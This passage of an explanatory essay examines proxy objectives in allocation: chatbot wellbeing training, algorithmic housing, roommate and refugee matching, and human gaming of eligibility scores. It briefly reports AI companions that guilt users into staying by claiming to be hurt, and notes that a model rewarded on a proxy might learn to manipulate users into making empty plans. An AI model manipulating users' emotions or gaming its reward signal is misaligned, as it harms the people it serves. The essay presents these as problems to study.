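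*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI companion both with its absence and with a more responsibly designed one. Some Replika users have felt guilty about leaving it because the software described itself as hurt. Such a companion may be better than no company but worse than one that lets users leave without guilt.

The company people would have without a chatbot depends partly on the council's own budget. If a council offers chatbots to people on the waiting list for volunteer visitors, the offer is justified because those people have nobody yet. But if the chatbots lower loneliness scores and the council then cuts the visits to save money, it has created the lack of company that was supposed to justify the chatbots.

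### Training models for long-term wellbeing

Training chatbots on people's choices between replies favours whatever pleases them in the moment. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider of large language models offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it. Developers would judge the mode by later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals.

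Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that the social benefits of AI, such as companionship and advice before a difficult conversation, show up immediately in users' ratings, while possible harms, such as weaker social skills or less patience with other people, develop slowly and go unrecorded. They want developers to consider these harms to individuals and society.

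The main obstacle is *credit assignment*, the machine-learning term for working out which actions contributed to a delayed result. If a user gets 20 replies a day for six months and then fills in a loneliness scale, the developer has one score for judging about 3,600 replies. Friends, illness and the weather will have affected that score too. Developers can compare whole versions of a model instead of single replies, but this requires many participants. The French researchers calculated that 8,000 participants are enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between two groups. A trial of that size would take four weeks to settle one choice between two versions.

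Developers could instead reward a quicker signal that predicts long-term wellbeing, such as whether a user made plans to see someone. That is easier, but it is another proxy, and the software might learn to get users to make plans that nobody keeps. Facebook's measure began as a signal of this kind.

The user's standards may also shift along with the outcome. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that developers usually treat people's goals as fixed, although a long relationship with an AI system can change them. A user who reports no regret after a year may have been well served, or may have come to expect less from other people. To tell which, developers would also need to ask about friendships and time spent with others, and to include people who have stopped using the product.

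An opt-in mode would make even this hard to interpret, because people who ask for a coach probably differ from those who don't. Comparing the two groups would have the same problem as comparing heavy and light users in the MIT and OpenAI trial. A provider could avoid this by first offering the mode to a random half of its users, then comparing everyone who was offered it, including those who declined, with everyone who wasn't.

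## Assigning people to homes, places and one another

A cash payment or a course of treatment goes to one person at a time. When officials decide where people live or who they are grouped with, each person is also part of what others receive. A council can add up everyone's welfare afterwards, but it can't predict the total by scoring each person separately and adding the scores, because how well a newcomer does in a flat, school or town depends on who else is there.

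### Two hundred newcomers in a hundred flats

An invented city houses 200 newcomers, 100 from each of two groups, in flats for two. Suppose that sharing with someone from the same group lowers a person's score on a loneliness scale by 3.0 points, and sharing with someone from the other group lowers it by 2.0. If x is the share of flats that are mixed, the average reduction is

3.0 − 1.0 × x

A program that maximises the total sets x to 0, so nobody lives with anyone from the other group. Random pairing would mix about half the flats, since 100 of each newcomer's 199 possible housemates belong to the other group. The city could also require the program to mix 40% of the flats. The last column of the table gives the results if a mixed flat is only 0.01 points worse than a same-group flat.

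| Pairing rule | Share of flats mixed | Average reduction, gap of 1.0 | Average reduction, gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 0% | 3.0 | 3.000 |
| Maximise, with 40% mixed | 40% | 2.6 | 2.996 |
| Random | About 50% | About 2.5 | About 2.995 |

Even with the tiny gap, the program separates the groups completely, gaining about one point in total across all 200 people compared with random pairing. It does this because its objective is linear, so each extra same-group flat adds the same amount however many there are already. Who lives with whom therefore depends only on the sign of the gap, while its size affects how much the city gains. If the true gap were zero and last year's survey had put it at 0.01 by chance, the city would separate everyone without any benefit.

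A bonus for mixing doesn't produce a balance if it is also linear. With a bonus of 0.9 points for each person in a mixed flat, the program still mixes no flats, and with a bonus of 1.1 it mixes all of them. For a balance, each additional mixed flat must add less benefit than the one before. For example, suppose every newcomer also gains 2x − x² points from living in a city where a share x of the flats is mixed. The average benefit is then 3 + x − x², which is highest, at 3.25, when half the flats are mixed.

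Common fairness checks would not detect the separation, because both groups get the same average reduction of 3.0. Measures of inequality can also miss separation. lexparsimon's *Note on beneficial AI and urban planning* rearranges the values on a map of London so that high and low values are in separate areas. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, stays the same because it depends only on how much each place has, not on what neighbouring places have.

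All these numbers are made up, but some universities have come close to testing whether people do better with a housemate from their own group.

### Roommates whom a university chose

Many American universities assign first-year students to shared rooms at random, so researchers can separate the effect of a roommate from the effect of choosing one. Roommates have a large effect on students' social lives. In The Conversation's *What to expect when a college assigns students to random roommates*, the economist Bruce Sacerdote describes a study of emails among thousands of students, which found that first-year roommates exchanged 45 times more emails with each other than with a random member of their year.

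The invented city example was based on the assumption that similar people get on better. *Interracial Friendships in College* found that Black and white students mostly had same-race friends, but that randomly assigned roommates of different races were as likely to become friends as same-race roommates. Friendship is not the same as relief from loneliness, and students at one college already share an age, a timetable and usually a language. Still, the result makes a gap as large as 1.0 look doubtful for students. It also shows why a system shouldn't infer compatibility from existing friendships, which partly reflect whom people happened to meet.

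Having a roommate of another race also seems to change attitudes. Boisjoly, Duncan and colleagues (2006), in *Empathy or Antipathy*, studied white students at a large state university. Those with randomly assigned Black roommates were more likely to support affirmative action and to consider a diverse student body essential to a good education. They also said they were more comfortable with members of minority groups. The researchers caution that their samples were too small for the findings to be definitive.

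Evidence about behaviour is less consistent. According to J-PAL's *Peer Effects, Diversity, and College Roommates in the United States*, a summary of the same research, students were no more likely to befriend or socialise with people from another racial group. But *Interracial Friendships in College* found, over a longer period, that White students assigned Black roommates later had a larger share of Black friends, even excluding the roommates themselves. The longer follow-up may explain the difference, or the results may vary by college.

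In 2018, Duke University in North Carolina stopped letting first-year students choose their roommates. Students had been finding each other on social media before they arrived and picking people with similar backgrounds and views, according to Times Higher Education's *Top US university bars freshers from selecting room-mates* (2018). Duke Today's *Unlikely Roommates, Surprise Friendships* (2024) lists Johns Hopkins, Tufts, New York University and Colgate among the other universities that require random assignment.

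Some incoming students disliked losing control over whom they would live with, although one told The Duke Chronicle that she looked forward to meeting people she otherwise wouldn't have met (*What do administrators, incoming students think about Duke's new random roommate policy*, 2018). Ryan Briggs, vice president of the Duke Black Student Alliance, raised a more serious objection. He worried about students having to live with a roommate who "institutionally" held much more power over them (*Duke’s roommate selection process to be randomized for diversity’s sake*, Washington Examiner).

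A Duke vice president told Inside Higher Ed that the number of students asking to change rooms in the first semester did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but a student may stay in a room they are unhappy with because moving is a nuisance. Inside Higher Ed also spoke to Hadeel Hamoud, a Muslim student who prays five times a day and at first felt uncomfortable sharing a room with someone who was not religious. A count of room-change requests would not include her discomfort. However, Duke Today reports that a study by the Duke psychologist Sarah Gaither found the policy a promising way to increase contact between racial groups and make students' friendships more diverse.

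### Groups in which the problem spreads

Spending time with peers can also be harmful. Towards No Drug Abuse is a prevention programme in which young people lead small group sessions, on the theory that teenagers listen to each other more than to adults. It reduced drug use among at-risk pupils in schools, but in a large 2007 trial, participants at particularly high risk seemed to end up at even greater risk. The researchers suspected *deviancy training*, in which peers encourage each other's harmful behaviour.

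Phenomenal World's *Machine Ethics, Part One* (2018) describes how a team at the University of Southern California tried to adapt the programme for homeless young people in Los Angeles. The team combined a model of how attitudes to drugs spread through friendships with a planning algorithm that looked for the grouping with the lowest total predicted drug use. When the team tried this on stored data about real young people, the algorithm put those at highest risk in one group and divided the rest among the other groups. The model predicted that the lower-risk participants would use substantially fewer drugs and the higher-risk ones substantially more.

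A hypothetical example shows how such a plan can score best. Suppose a program has 15 lower-risk participants and 5 higher-risk ones. If it spreads the higher-risk participants across the groups, each of them uses drugs on 2 fewer days a month and each of the others on 1 fewer, for a total of 25 fewer days. If it puts the higher-risk participants in a group of their own, each of them uses drugs on 6 more days a month and each of the others on 4 fewer, for a total of 30 fewer days. The second plan reduces the total by 5 more days, but it increases drug use among the people the program most needs to help.

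The Los Angeles team's model already included peer effects, so better modelling of spillovers would not have solved the problem, which was that the objective counted only the total. The researchers concluded that some trade-offs of this kind might be acceptable but others would not, and that the system needed safeguards before anyone used it with real groups.

### Suggested friends and housing quotas

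Friend suggestions on social networks affect many more people than room assignments do, although users can ignore them. Sites commonly suggest people who already share many friends with the user. Suppose Mina has ten friends on a site, eight of them from her own ethnic group. The strangers who share the most friends with her will probably come from that group too. Each suggestion she accepts adds to her ties with the group, so her next list is likely to be even more uniform. This can happen even if the site has no data on ethnicity, and the share of suggestions that users accept, which the site uses to measure success, may well rise.

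*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) simulates how suggesting new contacts affects people's opinions. When the simulated site connected people who shared many contacts, opinions polarised easily, even though nobody was trying to avoid disagreement. Connecting people who shared fewer contacts could moderate opinions. The simulations don't measure how much of the separation on a real site comes from its suggestions.

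In Singapore, by contrast, the state requires mixing. Most residents live in flats built by the Housing and Development Board, and since 1989 the government has capped each ethnic group's share of every block and neighbourhood. Chinese households, for example, may hold at most 87% of the flats in a block. Once a block reaches that cap, a Chinese owner there can still sell to a Chinese buyer, but a Malay or Indian owner can't, and so loses access to the largest group of buyers.

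Wong (2014), in *Estimating the Distortionary Effects of Ethnic Quotas in Singapore Using Housing Transactions*, used resale prices to measure these costs and found price differences of several per cent where a quota was binding. In 2022 the board began offering to buy back flats from some owners who had struggled to sell because of the quotas. The caps stop any group from filling a block, as the government intended, but the owners who pay for this are often members of the minorities. Any benefit from neighbours coming to know and trust each other is much harder to measure than the price of a flat.

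### How software places refugees

Refugee placement is the clearest case of automated systems helping to decide where people will live. The two leading programs are GeoMatch, developed by the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, and Annie MOORE, which the American resettlement agency HIAS began using in May 2018. Both recommend places where refugees are likely to find a job, and staff make the final decision.

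Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, set out the method behind GeoMatch:

1. Modelling. For each location, the software fits a separate model to the records of refugees who went there. It uses these models to predict every new arrival's chance of employment in every location, from facts such as age, country of origin and languages.
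2. Mapping. Families stay together, so the software combines the chances of all the adults in a family into one number for each location.
3. Matching. The software assigns families to locations so that the total of these numbers is as high as possible and no location exceeds its capacity.

The expected gain arises because different people do well in different places. In Switzerland, for example, French-speaking African refugees benefit more from their French in a French-speaking canton, or region, than in a German-speaking one.

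The second step includes a judgment about what counts as success, although it looks technical. Bansak and colleagues preferred to use the chance that at least one family member finds work. If the members' chances are independent, this is 1 minus the product of their chances of not finding work. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Annie, instead adds up the members' chances to get the expected number of jobs.

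Suppose a husband and wife would each have a 50% chance of work in one town, while in another she would have a 90% chance and he would have a 5% chance. The expected number of jobs is 1.0 in the first town and 0.95 in the second, so Annie's rule favours the first. The chance of at least one job is 75% in the first and about 90% in the second, so GeoMatch's preferred rule favours the second. Annie's rule puts more weight on both of them having work, while GeoMatch's puts more weight on the family having some income.

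Annie also checks whether a location can meet a family's other needs, such as help in their language or support for single parents, and whether it has enough housing, school places and English lessons. Refugees arrive week by week, so a program that always gives the next family the best available place may use up places that a later family needs more. Ahani, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement*, developed a version of Annie that accounts for likely future arrivals. It achieved more than 98% of the employment possible with perfect foresight, compared with less than 90% for methods that placed each batch as well as possible without looking ahead.

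### Gains in old records

The first evidence for both programs came from backtests, in which researchers rerun past placements on a computer. Bansak and colleagues predicted that GeoMatch would have raised the share of one American agency's refugees employed after 90 days from 34% to 48%, and the share employed in the third year in Switzerland from 15% to 26%. Ahani and colleagues predicted that Annie would have increased the number of HIAS refugees in work in 2017 by 22% to 38%, depending on the constraints staff applied.

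These backtests used the same predictions to choose the placements and to judge them. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that the software tends to choose places whose prospects the model has overestimated. This is another case of regressional failure, and it inflates the estimated benefit.

To measure how serious the problem could be, Bastani and colleagues built artificial data in which no placement system could help. Each refugee's chance of a job was the average of a personal score and a location score. For instance, suppose two refugees have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two towns have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Sending the first refugee to the first town and the second to the second gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 expected jobs, and swapping them gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The usual backtest still showed gains of around 60%.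 They say this shows that such a backtest can report a large gain when there is none, but does not prove the real programs ineffective.

The GeoMatch team replied with different calculations in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). One method uses only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and it gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. On the original American data, this and related methods give a gain of 10 to 21 percentage points, compared with about 13 from the old method. The original gain was therefore probably real, but the new estimates are imprecise, and several confidence intervals include zero.

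### The Swiss trial

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration has since tested GeoMatch on real arrivals, in the first randomised trial of such a system. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, followed 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family, placed between January 2020 and June 2023. A computer recommended the canton chosen by GeoMatch for half the cases and a random canton with a free place for the other half. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had produced the recommendation, and the officers followed it about 97% of the time. Each half had the same number of places in each canton, so GeoMatch could not do better by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

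| Outcome over three years | Without GeoMatch | Change with GeoMatch, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work (main outcome) | 22.3% | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) |
| An adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| An adult who kept one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 (1.5 to 9.6) |
| An adult with an open-ended contract | 34.7% | +4.5 (0.5 to 8.4) |
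| Someone in the case living outside the first canton | 5.4% | +0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) |

For individual refugees, employment after 36 months rose by 4.6 points, a little under half of the 11 points predicted by the 2018 backtest. The trial was a harder test than the backtest because GeoMatch had only half the cases to work with, had no data on education or work experience, and had learned from records that predated the pandemic. It had almost no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, but it raised the share of months in work by 3.9 points for those placed later. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits their explanation that the predictions became accurate again as the labour market recovered.

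The results for longer jobs and open-ended contracts give no sign that GeoMatch steered people into short, insecure jobs, which is a risk when a program uses months in work as its proxy. Bansak and colleagues estimate that GeoMatch costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run, excluding development costs, and saves the government about 1,350 francs over three years.

The separate sets of places could not prevent competition for jobs. A refugee whom GeoMatch placed well might take a restaurant job that would otherwise have gone to a local resident or to someone in the other half of the trial. The trial's results would then show a gain even though total employment had not changed. This effect was probably small, because the 2,000 cases were spread over 26 cantons and more than three years, but it would matter more if a country used the software for everyone.

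### What a job leaves out

In *Migration as Submodular Optimization*, Gölz and Procaccia (2018) object to adding up migrants' separate chances of finding work, because migrants may compete for the same jobs. If five engineers each have an 80% chance of finding work in a town, the sum predicts four jobs, even if the town has only two vacancies. They give the example of the roughly 331,000 Jews who moved from the Soviet Union to Israel in 1990 and 1991. Many were engineers and doctors, and they saturated the local job markets in those professions.

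Gölz and Procaccia propose a *submodular* objective, in which each extra person adds less the more there already are. If f(S) is the number of people in work when the set of placements is S, and T contains all of S and more, then adding placement p satisfies

f(S and p) − f(S) ≥ f(T and p) − f(T)

In their simulations, taking competition into account often raised employment by 10% or more. They consider the simpler assumption reasonable for refugee resettlement at its current scale but expect it to fail for larger migrations.

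Newcomers also help each other. Earlier Swiss research cited by Bansak and colleagues found that a 10% larger community from the same country raised a refugee's chance of work after three years by about 0.3 percentage points. Living on the side of the French-German language border where the local language matched their own more than doubled refugees' employment over the first five years. The trial's version of GeoMatch could make little use of either effect, because Swiss rules spread each large nationality across the cantons in fixed proportions. Like the 40% rule in the invented city, these quotas lower the measured outcome somewhat in order to disperse people.

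Receiving communities have an interest in how an agency spreads families too. When Ahani and colleagues let Annie maximise employment without any rule on family size, it sent many single people to just three locations with good job prospects, and other places got much larger families on average. Local organisations volunteer to receive refugees in the American system, so an arrangement that they consider unfair could reduce support for resettlement. Ahani and colleagues tested a minimum average family size for every location, using the 2017 arrivals and actual capacities:

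| Minimum average family size in each location | Predicted gain in employment |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 2 | 27.9% |
| 2.5 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 7.4% |

A moderate rule removes roughly a third of the gain. The strictest one removes most of it, partly because families averaged only 2.55 members, so the program could not meet the minimum everywhere and left 79 families unplaced. These are backtests of the kind that Bastani and colleagues criticise, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

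Fairness between groups of refugees can require a much smaller sacrifice. In an example from *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023), members of one group have a 70% chance of finding work in the better of two places and a 40% chance in the other, while members of a second group have chances of 68% and 39%. Sending the first group to the better place and the second to the other gives 1.09 expected jobs for each pair of people, one from each group. Swapping the groups gives 1.08. A program that maximizes only this total will always send the first group to the better place, for a gain of 0.01 expected jobs per pair.

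Ahani and colleagues cite a well-known list of ten indicators of integration, including health, housing and education, but American agencies systematically record only whether a refugee has a job 90 days after arrival. Early work does predict later work. In the Swiss data, refugees with a job at the end of their first year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third. But a woman who starts cleaning offices in her second month may have less time to learn English or retrain as a nurse, and the agency would still count her as a success at 90 days.

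Family ties get some protection. The agencies usually place refugees near any relatives they have in the country, so the software mainly places people who have none. Annie also keeps linked cases together, such as those of adult siblings. Friends and fellow worshippers do not get this protection. A man sent to a different state from his closest friend in the refugee camp may become lonely, and his loneliness will not appear in his employment record.

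Later moves could reveal some of these losses, since unhappy people tend to leave. In the Swiss trial, only about one case in twenty had a member living outside the first canton within three years, but this is weak evidence of contentment because Swiss law restricts moves between cantons.

The most direct remedy would be to ask refugees where they want to live. According to Ahani and colleagues, neither the United Nations refugee agency nor the US State Department does this. Swiss officials consider only narrow exceptions, such as close family and health needs. Bansak and colleagues suggested in 2018 that GeoMatch could maximise a weighted average of refugees' preferences and their predicted success, if the preferences were collected. Refugees may know little about the towns in a country they have never seen, but they know whether they want to live in a city, or near a mosque or a cousin.

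### When people choose their own kind

People sometimes want separation, though designers often treat it as damage. A Somali family may choose a street with other Somali families because the neighbours can explain a school letter, recommend an employer and look after a child. The Swiss research on communities from the same country suggests that such contacts have practical value. On desire theories of welfare, getting the neighbours one wants is also a benefit in itself. Living with people of the same background can offer a kind of privacy too, since a Muslim student who shares a room with another Muslim doesn't have to explain her prayers.

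Compulsory mixing also places a greater burden on minorities. Suppose a hall has 100 students in double rooms, 10 of them from a minority. With random pairing, a minority student has a 91% chance of a roommate from the majority, while a majority student has only a 10% chance of one from the minority. Nearly all the minority students therefore take part in the contact that is supposed to benefit everyone, but few of the others do. The attitude changes that Boisjoly and colleagues reported were among white students, and a university that measures only those changes could miss the burden on their roommates.

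Free choice can also leave other people worse off. When students with wide social networks pair up before term, those who know nobody get whoever is left. Neighbours who all come from the same place may pass on news of jobs quickly, but only of jobs that some of them already know about. Whether the state should limit choice for these reasons depends partly on how long the assignment lasts. Requiring a student at Duke to live with a stranger for a year is a much smaller imposition than applying a quota to the sale of a family's home.

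Automated separation is harder to defend than chosen separation, because a program that puts every newcomer with their own group also separates those who would have liked a mixed flat. The invented city could ask newcomers what they prefer. Suppose 30 people in each group would do just as well with a housemate from the other group. Pairing these people across groups would mix 30% of the flats without changing the average reduction in loneliness. Mixing 40% would then require only ten more mixed flats and would lower the average reduction from 3.0 to 2.9, instead of 2.6.

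To do this, the city's housing office would have to record sensitive information about people's ethnicity and how they feel about living with others. Ahani and colleagues note that people may withhold such information even when sharing it would help them, because they don't know how officials will use it or who else will see it. Refugees who fled a government that kept lists of people like them have good reason to be careful.

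## How people respond when a score decides

People who fear officials may leave facts off a form, while those who want something from officials may add false facts or change a true one to earn points. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as adversarial failure, which can make even a well-chosen proxy unreliable.

### A grant with a cutoff

In a hypothetical example, a charity scores households for hardship from 0 to 100 and offers £200 to those scoring at least 60. It has 200 grants and 400 applicants, 100 each with true scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70. In the first year, nobody outside the charity knows how staff award the points, and the grants go to the 200 households with true scores of 60 or 70, as the charity intended.

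In the second year, a form-filling service works out which answers earn points. Each false point costs a household £12 in fees, time and the risk of a penalty. A household at 50 can spend £120 to gain £200, while a household at 40 would have to spend £240 for the same gain. Suppose half the households at 50 buy the extra points. The charity now has 250 qualifying households, so it pays the 100 at 70 points and draws lots among the 150 that show 60. About 33 honest households at 60 miss out. The score has become less informative, because the average true score of households showing 60 points is now 56.7.

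In the third year the charity raises the cutoff to 70. Households at 60 will now pay £120 to exaggerate, because they still gain £80, but those at 50 would need 20 false points and give up. If everyone does what pays best, all 200 grants reach the right households again. But 100 of those households have spent a total of £12,000 on false paperwork, and any household at 60 that refuses to lie gets nothing.

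### Colombia's poverty score

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poorer households for a Census of the Poor. A computer program turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people.

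At first, the number of people did not clearly jump at the cutoff score of 47. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored at or just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years.

Some families probably cheated. There were stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children for the interview. But much of the evidence points to officials. One municipality's records list about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods as interviewed on a single day. The same supervisor signed for them all, and they all had the same schooling, earnings, possessions and score of 31. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people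 in a national survey. When the researchers recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers before the program calculated the score.

Local politicians had a motive, because insurance could win votes. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party's next candidate. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close. The politicians' tactics changed with what they and the voters knew about the rule. Before the formula came out, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and in those years the number of interviews rose before elections.

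Camacho and Conover also tested innocent explanations. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no jump at a score of 47, so a change in the economy was an unlikely cause. The split of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods barely changed, so officials had not simply become better at finding poor people.

Households can produce the same pattern without officials' help, as McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found with a welfare score in the country of Georgia. Keeping the formula secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent an honest family from finding out why its score is wrong.

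### Balloon pumps and donor hearts

In October 2018, the United States replaced its three levels of priority for donor hearts with six. A heart patient's status depends partly on which treatment the doctors have chosen, whereas the UK liver score draws on blood tests and age. A balloon pump, a device in the aorta that inflates and deflates to help the heart, can put a patient in status 2, the second-highest level. Patients with a longer-lasting implanted pump generally go into status 4.

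During consultations in 2016, some people warned that doctors would use balloon pumps to gain priority for their patients. The committee tightened the criteria but left the pump in status 2, because patients with one were then dying at about the same rate as others at that level. After the change, the share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% to nearly 40%, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing for the board of the national transplant network. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 7.0% to 24.9%. It calls the use of pumps to gain priority the "device game" and describes it as rampant.

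Part of the increase would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment. The new rules moved patients with balloon pumps up the list, so a larger share of heart recipients had a pump. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* says the policy was intended to give hearts to sicker patients, and notes that better technology may also have kept more critically ill patients eligible. In the high-urgency group it studied, fewer patients died or deteriorated while waiting, and survival three years after transplant stayed about the same. Balloon pumps are also cheap and easy to insert, which makes them a sensible choice in an emergency or when drugs fail.

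Death rates on the waiting list are a better test of gaming. If doctors had kept fitting pumps only to patients as sick as before, those patients should still have been dying at about the same rate as others in status 2, but by 2022 their death rate was closer to that of status 3. Carmack also reports that between 65% and 83% of 2,206 balloon-pump registrations listed no earlier attempt to stabilise the patient with the heart drugs that doctors can try first. The rules had not required one, so this does not prove that any particular pump was unnecessary. But together the two findings suggest that doctors had started using pumps in less urgent cases.

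Balloon pumps and similar devices do not generally help patients with certain rarer heart diseases. Yet *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* found that these patients tended to join the list at status 4 and receive their transplants at the more urgent status 2, apparently because they were given balloon pumps. Their transplant rates rose and their short-term outcomes did not change. The pumps may have compensated for a rule that measured urgency by treatments unsuited to these patients.

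A doctor who fits an unnecessary pump may still be doing her best for her own patient, who gets a heart sooner. The patient takes on a risk of bleeding and other complications, and somebody else on the list waits longer. That person may more often be a woman, since pump use rose more among men, according to the University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?*

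Doctors can also ask for an exception, arguing that a patient is as urgent as others at a higher level. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that exceptions make up about 30–40% of listings and that over 95% of requests are approved. In the top two levels, patients with exceptions die less often while waiting than other patients at those levels. But *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found that their death rates were much higher than those in the levels below, so most were at roughly the right level.

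In December 2023, the transplant network's board approved a rule that doctors must normally show that drugs have failed before a patient with a balloon pump can be listed at status 2. The rule exempted emergencies. It also covered similar catheter-based devices, so that doctors could not avoid it by switching to another pump. The committee had considered moving patients with balloon pumps to status 3, but that would have penalised those for whom a pump is the best treatment.

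### Rules that leave nothing to gain by lying

The charity could also design its rule so that exaggeration never pays. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, work out the best way to do this. Let α(s) be the probability that an applicant with score s gets the grant, and let c(t|s) be the cost of passing off a true score of s as t, measured as a fraction of the grant's value. A rule is *falsification-proof* if, for every pair of scores,

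α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s)

If applicants are to have no reason to lie, the extra chance of a grant from a higher score must be worth no more than it costs to fake that score. A sharp cutoff breaks this condition because someone just below it can win a whole grant with a tiny lie. The charity must therefore use a lottery for households near the line, so that the chance of a grant rises gradually with the score.

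Ten false points cost £120, or 0.6 of a grant, so under a falsification-proof rule, neighbouring groups' chances of a grant can differ by at most 60 percentage points. The second column shows the most accurate such rule if the charity gives out all 200 grants.

| True score | Chance of a grant under the honest rule | Average gain under the honest rule | Gain with a cutoff of 70 and exaggeration |
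|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | £0 | £0 |
| 50 | 20% | £40 | £0 |
| 60 | 80% | £160 | £80 |
| 70 | 100% | £200 | £200 |

The honest rule is somewhat less accurate, because twenty grants go to households at 50 while twenty households at 60 get none. But nobody spends money on false paperwork, and on average no group does worse than under the higher cutoff.

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove a general version of this result for cases where each extra false point is easier to add as the lie grows. The most accurate rule then relies on some deserving applicants exaggerating, as the cutoff of 70 did, and switching to the best falsification-proof rule leaves no applicant worse off. At the most favourable point in one numerical example, the switch reduces the value of the allocation by 6.25% and raises applicants' total welfare by 144%.

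A falsification-proof rule can also be the best rule overall if the planner cares about more than accuracy. Let ζ be the weight on applicants' welfare and ξ the weight on the harm that lying does to everyone else. That harm can be large. After transplant providers in Germany manipulated the liver waiting list, organ donations fell by 20% to 40%. Suppose each extra point raises the value of giving someone a grant by ω, and ŝ is the score at which a grant becomes worthwhile. Under some further assumptions about costs, honesty is optimal if

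c(ŝ + ξ/ω | ŝ − ζ/ω) ≥ 1

The gap between the two scores in the formula widens as the planner cares more about applicants or about outsiders. Honesty is optimal once the gap is so wide that faking a rise from the lower score to the higher one would cost at least as much as the grant is worth. If faking costs £12 a point, the charity's two scores would have to be about 17 points apart. This condition is easier to meet when lying is expensive. It is also easier to meet when the score is a weak guide to need, because the charity then loses less by relying on it less.

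The charity would have to know how hard it is for applicants to lie, which is difficult to find out because applicants differ in their honesty and in the help they can buy. In some cases the method cannot use the score at all and has to treat everyone alike. This happens, for example, when the difficulty of lying grows with the square of the size of the lie, because very small lies then take almost no effort. A lottery is also hard to defend to a family at 60 points that loses to one at 50.

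American lung allocation already ranks patients by a continuous score instead of broad levels, and officials are considering the same for hearts. Anagnostides and colleagues expect this to reduce the reward for slightly changing a patient's treatment near a boundary between levels, but doctors could still manipulate the facts that go into the score.

### Advice that displaces someone else

Some systems offer *algorithmic recourse*, which tells rejected applicants the easiest change that would reverse the decision, such as paying off one debt. The advice usually assumes that nobody else's result will change. But if the invented council has only 100 flats, an applicant who moves from 101st place to 100th pushes somebody else off the list. If 50 applicants follow the same advice, many will make the change and still not get a flat.

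Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, study this problem with several providers, such as banks. They value a match between applicant i and provider j at e^(−γcᵢⱼ), where cᵢⱼ measures how hard it is for the applicant to qualify and γ controls how quickly the value falls as difficulty rises. The *welfare gap* is the difference between the total value if everyone could take their easiest option and the highest total that the available places allow.

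Suppose two banks have one loan each, and γ is 1. Dana's cost would be 1 at the first bank and 2 at the second, while Eli's would be 1 and 4. Advising them separately would send both to the first bank, for a predicted total value of 0.736. That bank can accept only one of them, so the best feasible plan sends Eli there and Dana to the second, for a total of 0.503. The welfare gap is 0.233, and it would disappear if the second bank's loan could move to the first.

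In experiments on artificial and real data, Khotanlou and colleagues came close to the best possible welfare by making small changes to where the places were. This requires a central planner who can coordinate the providers, and it cannot fix a shortage of places like the one on the council's waiting list. When there are too few places, advice to pay off debts may still leave applicants better off, but advice on how to word a form only changes who gets a place.

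### The people who run the system

Staff also respond to measures of their own work. In the United States, regional organisations offer donor organs to patients in order of priority, but they may skip the list if an organ is at risk of going to waste. Anagnostides and colleagues report that in 2021 officials began monitoring these organisations more closely for wasted organs. The share of kidneys allocated out of order rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023, and the number of discarded organs also increased. After federal officials began scrutinising out-of-order allocation, its rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026.

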